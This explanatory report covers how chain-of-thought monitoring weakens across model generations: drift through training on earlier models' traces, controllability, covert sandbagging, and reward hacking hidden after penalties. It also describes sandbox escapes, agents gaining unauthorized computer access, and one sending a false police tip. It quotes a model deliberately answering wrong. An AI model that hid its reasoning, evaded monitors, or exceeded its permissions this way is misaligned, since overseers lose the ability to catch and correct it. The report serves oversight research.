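Forethought cites experiments in which filtering failed to stop this kind of transfer. This is its reply to the objection that developers choose most traces because they lead to correct answers, that a solution to a geometry problem has little to do with values, and that any examples picked to teach values should be few and easy to replace. In one experiment, a student model picked up a teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every case in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a student picked up its teacher's positive attitude toward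 something, although language models had screened the data for exactly that attitude.

Forethought also relies on the persona selection model, a theory that when a model learns to give a particular reply, it also learns to be the kind of character who would give it. Someone who reads all of an author's books and letters gets a good sense of the author's character, even from passages about unrelated subjects. A new model trains on far more of its predecessor's writing than that, so it could plausibly pick up the predecessor's general character along with its methods for solving problems.

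The theory fits the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which harmless prompts gradually made models comply with unsafe requests. But neither the theory nor the experiments predict how strong the effect will be in a frontier model. A developer's later training also directly affects values through its own examples and rewards. For instance, DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning for safety after the model had copied older traces, so whatever R1 inherited had to persist through that later training.

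Forethought acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure and expects it to vary with the kind of behaviour. A developer can usually correct a narrow habit it has noticed by adding examples of the opposite. Broad attitudes and long-term goals could be much harder to change between generations, since they may influence many traces slightly without being obvious in any of them. Wording seems to follow the same pattern. DeepSeek removed language mixing within one generation because it knew what to look for, while o3's odd vocabulary lasted through at least two more releases.

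This makes old mistakes harder to find as well as harder to fix. Redwood Research worries that earlier models' reasoning may already have changed in ways that OpenAI's staff would now struggle to discover, and that later models depend too heavily on those models for the problem to be fixed cleanly. It estimated only about a 3% chance that the training in which OpenAI's graders accidentally saw models' reasoning suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs. But if that did happen, future models that learn from the affected ones could inherit the misalignment, and their developers would have lost some of the evidence that might have warned them.

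## Can reasoning stay readable and still become harder to monitor?

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol left things out of their reasoning without using any strange words. Cases like these led to a third view, that both sides of the argument about drift are focusing on the wrong thing, because a monitor can lose the information it needs even when every sentence is in good English.

Readable reasoning could become harder to monitor because a model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers before it writes anything, or because it gets better at controlling what it writes. In the earlier supplier example, a remark about the manager decided the choice, but the model wrote only about cost and delivery times. The choice was easy enough to make without written reasoning, so the model didn't need to mention the remark. On a harder problem it would be more likely to mention it, but a model with good control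 over its written reasoning might still leave it out.

Researchers call these two abilities no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how well it can shape its reasoning text on request while still solving the task. Neither measures how readable the reasoning is.

### How OpenAI tests monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests on 18 December 2025, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, explains how the tests work. To grade a monitor's answers, the researchers need to know what the model did and why, so they build tasks that reveal both.

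Some tasks change one thing in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the monitor should find signs of that influence in the reasoning. The test with the patient's suggested diagnosis works this way. Another test gives the model a cybersecurity question and warns that it won't be deployed if it is found to have advanced knowledge. One model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it.", which a monitor can easily detect.

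Other tasks have only a few possible routes to the right answer. If a problem needs the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders after division, a correct answer means the model must have used it, and the monitor looks for it in the trace. In one failure, the model used the theorem vaguely, in confusing text, and never named it. In the last kind of task, the result alone is enough to show what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

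Guan and colleagues score the monitor by

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR and TNR are again the shares of real cases that the monitor flags and of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses by flipping a coin scores 0.25. The more familiar F1 score depends on how common the behaviour is. With both rates at 99%, F1 is 0.99 if half the cases are cheating but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred is, while g-mean² stays at 0.98. This matters for comparing generations, because a newer model may cheat less often than an older one.

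At the end of 2025 the results were fairly reassuring. Most models were easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor than short ones. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. The monitor also did better when it could ask follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind the model's replies. When researchers trained models to obscure their reasoning, the tests detected this.

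These tests also bear on the dispute about drift, because a model's score should fall if its strange wording hides something the monitor needs. OpenAI's models have the best-documented strange vocabulary, yet they tended to score higher than other companies' models when each used its longest reasoning setting. This is decent evidence that a model can use odd words without being hard to monitor. But the monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking, which belongs to the same family and may interpret that vocabulary better than another company's model would. Rerunning the tests with a monitor from another company would show how much this affected the scores.

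In April 2026, OpenAI released data and code for many of the tests and added results for o3 and several GPT-5 models to their existing system cards, so other developers can now report comparable figures.

### Why researchers track two proxies

Direct tests depend on models misbehaving, since a monitor can only catch misbehaviour that happens. As models behave better in testing, the cases become too few to measure. The two proxies give an earlier warning because they concern what a model could do if it had a reason to.

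A model has to use written text to carry out long chains of serial steps, but it can complete shorter ones inside its layers, where a reader can't see them. Researchers estimate how long a chain can stay inside the layers by having a model answer mathematics problems without written working, and they measure each problem's difficulty by the time a person would need to solve it.

A large increase in how much work a model can do without writing can still leave many tasks that need written reasoning. As an invented example, suppose the harmful tasks we care about would take a person between 1 and 1,000 minutes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model that can do 6 minutes' worth of work without writing could do log(6) / log(1,000), or about 26%, of these tasks that way. At 40 minutes' worth, the share rises to about 53%, and the other 47% still need written reasoning.

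A model that can do a task silently, without writing out its reasoning, may still write it out by default. If a model has excellent control over what it writes but can't do the task silently, it would need to hide its reasoning in text that seems to be about something else to evade monitoring, which researchers call steganography. Monitoring is therefore hardest when a model can both do the task silently and control what it writes.

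Both proxies measure only ability, so a model that can omit something when a user tells it to may never do so on its own. The mathematics problems may also be a poor guide to other work, such as planning a long intrusion into a computer system. Low controllability doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. GPT-5.5 had very little control over its reasoning by OpenAI's measure, but it still failed to mention that the patient's suggestion had affected its diagnosis.

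What a model can do without chain of thought may not be the limit of the danger. Written reasoning can help it with the innocent parts of a task, while the objectionable decision may be simple enough to make without written reasoning. The model might therefore do harmful work well beyond what it could manage with no reasoning text at all.

### Models had little control in March 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* announced the first large test of controllability, called CoT-Control, in March 2026. Each of its over 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. The problems cover science, general knowledge, software and tool use. The instructions include writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, and adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score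 is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

All thirteen reasoning models did badly at controlling their reasoning as instructed. The frontier models scored from 0.1% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its reasoning 2.7% of the time but its outputs 61.9% of the time, so its low score didn't come from misunderstanding this kind of instruction. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it.

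Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains tapered off with size. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell in one open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, during reinforcement learning on only mathematics problems. Its score dropped by more than a factor of ten.

OpenAI also tried to motivate the models by telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning, which raised control slightly. Prompts found by an automated search raised control on the instructions used in the search, but the improvement carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

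OpenAI took this low level of control as good news, since a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise a plan either. But disguising a plan may only require leaving out one fact, which could be much easier than changing the form of every sentence. Avoiding a keyword is therefore more relevant to monitoring than writing in lowercase. OpenAI acknowledged that the test might overestimate or underestimate the control that matters. It also wrote that nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and it began reporting the score for each new frontier model.

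### Model-written data can increase control

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) finds that better pretraining and some changes to the architecture improve what models can do without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

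The pretraining result uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token)),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more silent reasoning, because much human writing gives the result of a calculation without the working. To predict the last number in "a 15% tip on $62 is $9.30", a model has to calculate the tip first. A model that predicts such text better has, in part, become better at reasoning without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity and more silent reasoning are strongly correlated,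 and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and more extensively trained.

The finding about model-generated data is the most relevant one for successive generations, because it means that training on text from earlier models can make reasoning harder to monitor even if the new model's wording doesn't drift. OpenAI found that such data "can" increase control, which leaves open how often it does.

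The effect has two plausible causes. Chatbot text nearly always follows the instruction that came before it, whereas most human writing on the web isn't a reply to an instruction. A new model trained on a lot of chatbot text may learn that whatever comes after an instruction should follow it, including its own reasoning, which comes first. Training on reasoning traces could teach this more directly. If a developer asks an older model for traces in a certain style, or keeps only traces in that style, the new model practises making its reasoning fit a specification.

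Some methods for keeping reasoning readable might also make it harder to monitor, by training the model to control its reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in the target language, so the model practised adjusting the language of its reasoning to suit the prompt. The link is speculative, because DeepSeek didn't measure R1's control over its reasoning before and after this training.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training some copies of a model on human-written solutions and others on model-written solutions to the same problems. They could then repeat the model-written training without any example whose prompt says how the response should look. If the extra control disappeared, the model had learned it from examples of instruction-following. If it remained, something more general about model-written text would be responsible.

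Controllability would also be harder to filter out than strange wording. A developer can search a million traces for "marinade" and delete or rewrite the ones that contain it. Controllability concerns how the traces would change if the prompt changed. No single trace shows this, so a similar search can't find it. A developer who selects the plainest and most orderly traces could pass on much of it without noticing.

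Training on older models' text contributes to the loss of readability, but probably not much to models' growing ability to work without writing out their reasoning. Better pretraining would still increase that ability with each new model, even if a developer stopped reusing older models' text altogether.

### Why the results on reinforcement learning seem to conflict

More reinforcement learning lowered control in March, but OpenAI found in November that it could raise it. The training in the two cases may have been very different.

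The March result came from one small model that trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewarded it for following instructions about form. Frontier models train on many kinds of task, including some that reward following detailed instructions. Their ability to follow instructions in their answers could carry over to their reasoning.

Length could also explain much of the March result. Suppose a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and slips are independent. It would comply throughout a 50-sentence trace with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, but throughout a 300-sentence trace with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is a twelvefold fall with no change in the model's control over any one sentence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes traces longer, so a fair comparison needs traces of the same length from early and late in training.

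Control is also different from monitorability, though the two are easy to confuse. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the frontier scale of late 2025, which is compatible with either result about control. Xiong and colleagues got their largest early gain in monitorability from training on instruction-following. The same data could plausibly make a model more likely to mention what influenced it and also better able to leave it out when told to. Results would then improve on ordinary tests but worsen on tests that give the model a reason to hide something.

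### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, both proxies had risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's control over its reasoning with that of two earlier models, using only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The other two columns are calculated from the card's figures. The calculation for the last column assumes that every trace is 1,000 tokens long and that slips are independent.

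| Model | Traces that complied | Odds of complying | Chance of a slip per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.017 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 | 5% |

The traces are of similar length, so shorter reasoning can't explain the difference. Astra's figure is close to the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its ordinary outputs in March, although the two tests aren't strictly comparable.

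Even at one slip every couple of thousand tokens, and on the same assumptions, Astra would complete fewer than 1% of 10,000-token traces without a slip. Real slips probably aren't independent, since a model that has settled into writing in lowercase may tend to continue, but long reasoning should still be harder to control than short reasoning.

Results on OpenAI's tests of monitorability also got worse. Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model chose to underperform covertly. OpenAI found no sign of steganography, and its *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk may therefore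 be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, though the point about innocent working applies here too.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But flag counts are hard to interpret when monitorability is falling. If a monitor caught 90% of one model's misbehaviour and 45% of another's, the second model would get half as many flags for behaving just as badly. Nothing suggests that detection fell that far in ordinary use, so Astra probably did behave better, but the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

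#### Was it only a gain in intelligence?

OpenAI researchers attribute the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct training pressure on the reasoning or changes to the architecture. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the company's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026).

This would be the worst explanation for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because there would be no specific mistake to fix. Critics outside the company doubt that it fully explains the decline. They point out that the decline was larger than expected from earlier trends and conflicted with the March result on reinforcement learning.

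The control figures don't strongly support the point about trends. The odds of compliance rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then about eightfold from Sol to Astra. This looks more like a steady climb than a break, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Astra's rise looks far larger than the previous one in percentage points, but odds are a fairer scale for a figure that can't exceed 100%. The silent reasoning results support the critics better, since Astra scored far above any earlier model.

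Architecture is another possible cause. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. The model can then take more serial steps without writing more text, which should increase its no-CoT capability. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability is small. The lifecycle study does find that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT, but it doesn't show how much recurrent depth contributed in Astra's case.

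The critics point out that monitorability stayed almost perfect on some tests and fell most on those involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where honest reasoning could count against the model. If it fell only because Astra needed to write less, we would expect losses wherever the task had become easy, whether or not there was anything to hide. However, the tests also differ in how much reasoning they need, which could explain the pattern without any concealment. Researchers could check by comparing monitorability on sensitive and harmless tasks that Astra does equally well without reasoning.

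Pretraining data might also matter. The web now contains a lot of discussion about how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and a model trained on it may be quicker to treat its own reasoning as something others will see.

OpenAI's November study weakens the simplest version of its September explanation. Model-generated data is neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor a change to the architecture, so using it is consistent with OpenAI's denials. But if such data raises control, at least part of the change may come from a training choice. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in control in future models, which would be hard if intelligence alone were responsible. Most likely, better pretraining explains much of the silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data explain more of the control.

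### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies before release, so its results are a partial check on OpenAI's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which the institute published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

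The clearest change was in silent reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems estimated to take the student about 6 minutes. The institute had little time for its first tests of Astra, and it warned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the result.

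The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This fits the calculation about slips and suggests that long tasks will remain easier to monitor for a while. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

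In another test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

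The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Successful and undetected escapes therefore made up about 0.36 × 0.45, or 16%, of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. DERWENT's lower score shows that newer models don't always do better at this.

The result still matters for the dispute about reasoning text because developers will have to rely more on monitoring actions if reasoning becomes less informative, and this test suggests that action monitoring also has weaknesses. UK AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this is worrying because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and recent incidents, including one in the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes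 don't.

### How well do monitors that also see actions work?

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. This definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to deploy a model than one limited to reasoning, because developers rarely rely on reasoning alone.

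In the tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did moderately well. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. The reasoning therefore contained a lot of information that the actions didn't. A monitor can see that a program deletes a file, but it may need the reasoning to tell whether the model knew that it shouldn't. Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect from actions, because a wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model meant to give it.

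Monitors with access to the full context still work for Astra, but less well than they did for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". An OpenAI researcher described these monitors as still reliable in practice.

Some results are encouraging. Monitors that saw only actions did slightly better with Astra than with earlier models. When OpenAI gave Astra a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside its main task, a monitor that had access to everything and knew to look for unrelated mathematics always found it. In the UK institute's sandbox tests, monitors caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the decline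 will reverse by itself.

OpenAI has responded by monitoring more of what its models do. It checks every use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system for the company's internal traffic. Probes first check a model's activations for warning signs. A second model then reviews the activity, and further AI agents investigate anything suspicious before people respond. The probes don't need readable reasoning, but the later layers lose some evidence if the reasoning is incomplete or hard to follow.

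### What would strange wording add?

If models increasingly leave important information out of their reasoning, strange wording could become a bigger problem, because a reader who can't understand one mention of something would have fewer other mentions to rely on.

Suppose that a trace mentions a plan to cheat m times, and that a monitor understands each mention with probability u. If the mentions are worded differently enough to be independent, the monitor catches at least one with probability

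1 − (1 − u)^m.

With five mentions and u at 0.6, the monitor catches the plan 99% of the time. With one mention, it catches it 60% of the time. Drift that barely affects monitoring while models write freely could therefore weaken it a lot once they write less. In practice the mentions wouldn't be fully independent, since a monitor that misinterprets "watchers" once will probably misinterpret it every time. Repetition would then help less, and drift would weaken monitoring more even when models write at length.

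This could make past results misleading. OpenAI's older models were fairly easy to monitor despite their vocabulary, but they also had much less control over their reasoning. Nobody has tested a model that combines o3's wording with Astra's control.

#### Reading the reasoning after something goes wrong

The effect may be greatest for people who investigate incidents. They have to work out what an agent did, in what order and why, and convince other people, whereas a live monitor only has to raise an alarm. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK institute, treats investigation as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and other organisations, and examines five sources of evidence, including written reasoning. It concludes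 that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents worked together over several days to gain unauthorized access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the agents' written reasoning to investigate. O'Keefe and Winter also list incidents involving Anthropic's and Google's models, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. They argue that developers shouldn't make AI more capable if that makes it harder for people to scrutinize.

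Server logs can show which computer an agent entered and when, but usually not whether the agent knew it lacked permission or misunderstood its task. The reasoning may be the only direct evidence on these questions. To take an invented example, an agent might write that "the watchers want this done". If "watchers" means the users, the agent may have misread its instructions. If it means the graders, the agent may have been chasing a reward, which would point to a fault in its training. The developer would need a different remedy in each case.

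METR, which is among the most experienced readers of such text, may already have made this kind of mistake with GPT-5's use of "Redwood".

The amount of text makes this worse. A group of agents working for several days can write far more than any team could read, so investigators have to search for keywords or have another model do the first reading. A search for "grader" will miss passages that say "watchers" instead, and nobody would know to look for them even though they are in the files.

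Investigators have more time than a live monitor, and they can compare how a model uses a word across thousands of traces. If they have access to the model, they can also replace the word and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Schoen's failed attempt to write a dictionary for o3 suggests that these methods won't always work. Even then, the strange trace stays on file and someone may understand it later, which isn't possible if the model never wrote its reason down.

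## Ways to keep reasoning readable, and what each one costs

Investigators need reasoning they can follow and that includes the model's actual reasons. Training that makes reasoning easier to read can also remove some of those reasons from it. If a developer penalizes reasoning in which a model plans to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

Training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They gave a model coding tasks and let it edit the tests that its code had to pass. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. The model soon learned to cheat, and described the cheating so openly in its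 reasoning that a monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly every case. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. At first this produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With further training, the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on cheating. The researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a slightly worse or more expensive model in return for not training its reasoning to satisfy a monitor, which they call a "monitorability tax".

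Pressure on a model's reasoning is riskiest when the penalty depends on what the model admits. R1's reward for staying in one language was less risky and gave the model no reason to hide anything, since an admission of cheating written in English earned as much as any other English text. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that reasoning stayed legible under pressure in some earlier experiments but not in others, and this difference in the kind of pressure may be part of the reason.

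### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

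In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though this is only one pair of small runs.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and would have mentioned about 80 of the 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would therefore have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, by 61%, so the model was probably also describing its shortcuts more briefly or in milder terms. If the terms were milder, the penalty affected both the model's wording and its honesty, and a monitor that searched for the usual words would miss even more shortcuts.

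A successor could also learn to use shortcuts without mentioning them. On the same assumption, even if a developer removed every trace that mentions a shortcut, traces from the end of the run would contain about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as traces from the start. A developer may also prefer the late traces, since Microsoft AI found that models learn better from them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. Outsiders can't tell whether pressure on the reasoning contributed to this control.

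### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

At the end of 2025, Guan and colleagues listed accidental pressure on reasoning among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported cases of such pressure.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases at Anthropic. The largest is the technical error already mentioned, which affected about 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6's training affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, but these came mostly near the end, when they may have influenced the finished model more. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

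Redwood thinks that someone who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the largest error. The chance of seeing at least one affected episode is

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%.

The chance of catching an error that affects one episode in 10,000 is only about 1%. An automatic test would work better for rare errors. It would change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the grader's score changes. Redwood estimates that a reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build, which would make this the protection that takes the least work, although it prevents only accidents.

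Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood doubts that these errors are the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt attributes more of the difference to spillover from answers, because Claude doesn't seem to distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers. The traces that Anthropic trains new models on before reinforcement learning may also include cases where an older model clearly did some reasoning without writing it down, and a new model could learn that habit from them.

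OpenAI found its cases by building a system that scans past training runs for graders with access to the reasoning. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, such graders scored 1.5% of trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. OpenAI concluded that these graders probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability test results stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on reasoning and found that several properties of the text didn't change much. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

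Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The rest of its concern is about rare admissions. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader marked it down only in those. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories in a million. (Redwood's published figure for this case is ten times too high, because of a slip in the multiplication.)

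An effect this rare would hardly change the graders' average scores. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different prompts might already disagree 3% of the time. The monitorability score could also stay the same, because a model can stop mentioning such goals without its reasoning changing in other ways. But if the run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 15 in a million would still be 150 million tokens. Nobody has published evidence on whether that is enough to teach a model not to mention such goals.

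Even then, Redwood thinks the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was attempting it. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much the graders' average score changed when they saw the reasoning, compared with how much scores normally vary in training.

### Pressure that comes through the answer

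Hiding the reasoning from every grader doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well, which is the spillover that researchers suspect in Claude. The paper also identifies a second effect, which arises because the model writes its reasoning before its answer. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

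This follows from the earlier formula for the KL objective, in which a trace gains probability according to p(z), the chance that it leads to a rewarded answer. If frank traces more often lead to answers that the grader scores low, they become rarer even though they are never shown to a grader. The paper's two countermeasures, one for each effect, gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training, so part of the monitorability tax may be avoidable.

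### Filtering traces before the next model learns from them

A developer can also clean the training data instead of changing the reward. A judge scores each trace for legibility, and the developer discards or rewrites the hard-to-read ones before training the next model. The model that wrote the traces receives no penalty, so cleaning the data doesn't teach it to hide anything. Cleaning reduces the drift that the next model inherits, but not the drift that the next model's own reinforcement learning adds.

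R1 is still the best example of filtering, but DeepSeek combined it with rewriting and a language reward. There seems to be no published experiment comparing two successor models that differed only in whether their training traces were filtered for legibility. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of what is known about how open models are trained, calls today's mostly readable reasoning a "happy accident" that developers should protect by watching their post-training methods.

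A filter doesn't need to be very good to stop a habit it can recognise. Take a shorthand whose odds grow by half in each generation, as in the earlier illustration. If the filter removes a share e of the traces that contain it, and no others, each generation multiplies the odds by

1.5 · (1 − e).

The shorthand dies out if e is more than a third.

Habits that the judge misses are harder to stop. Suppose gibberish and a word with a private meaning each appear in 1% of traces, and both would grow at this rate without a filter. The judge catches 90% of traces with gibberish but only 10% of those with the private meaning. After five generations, the gibberish has almost disappeared, but the private meaning has spread to about 4% of traces. The judge then flags few traces, and the same model may also be the monitor. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern that fixing only the reward hacks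 a monitor finds could favour hacks it misses, though they had not seen evidence of this.

Filtering also removes data, possibly where developers need it most. If half the traces are on hard problems, and a judge rejects 40% of those but only 5% of the traces on easy problems, the share on hard problems falls to 39%. Rewriting avoids this loss but takes more computing power, and it can make the text a less accurate record of the original reasoning. A rewriter might turn "I'll fake this value so the test passes" into "I'll use a placeholder value here". The new sentence is easy to read, but training on it teaches the successor to describe cheating as ordinary work.

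A filter for legibility mainly affects wording, but a careless one can also make the traces less honest. The judge should score only whether a reader can follow the trace. The developer can check the code or the answer for cheating separately, so that omitting the cheating from the trace gives no advantage.

### Keeping fresh human text in every round

The main advantage of fresh human text over a filter is that it dilutes every inherited habit, including those nobody has noticed. In the earlier illustration, shorthand stayed rare when more than a third of each round's data was fresh.

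Replacing some model-generated training data with human writing mostly affects the wording of the reasoning. It could also help with honesty indirectly, because OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and using less of it might slow that increase. Nobody has tested this. Human writing isn't a particularly good example of candour, since published solutions leave out most false starts and people seldom write down that they are about to cheat.

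Finding enough qualified writers is the larger problem. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on a million traces of about 7,500 words each and wants people to write a third of them. At 40 words a minute, each of those traces would take about three hours to type. Together they would take about a million hours, or 500 people working full time for a year. Dictation would be faster, and a large AI company could pay for either, but it would have much more trouble finding enough people who can solve the problems that frontier models now train on.

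The developer could reuse the same human traces in every generation, as Shumailov and colleagues did with a tenth of their original text. But those traces would cover older and easier problems, and odd wording could still build up on the new ones. Making half of the data fresh also didn't fix everything in Han's experiment, where answers kept ending earlier. The benefit lasts only while the developer keeps adding the text.

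### Writing for a weaker checker

In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Jan Hendrik Kirchner used a prover-verifier game to train models to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solutions and repeated the process.

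Rewarding models only for correct answers made their solutions harder to check. Training with a prover-verifier game made the helpful solutions easier to check, both for the verifier and for people working under a time limit, but accuracy improved less than with a reward for correctness alone.

The game affects how the steps are worded and requires them to support the answer, which is a narrow kind of honesty. It doesn't test whether the steps are the model's real reasons. In the supplier example, a sound argument about delivery times would satisfy a checker even if the manager's preference had decided the choice.

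The solutions in the game were also written for someone else to read. Rewarding private reasoning in the same way would put direct pressure on it, because a model rewarded for convincing a checker may learn to leave out its doubts. Applying the game only to the final answer is safer, although some of the effect could still carry over into the reasoning.

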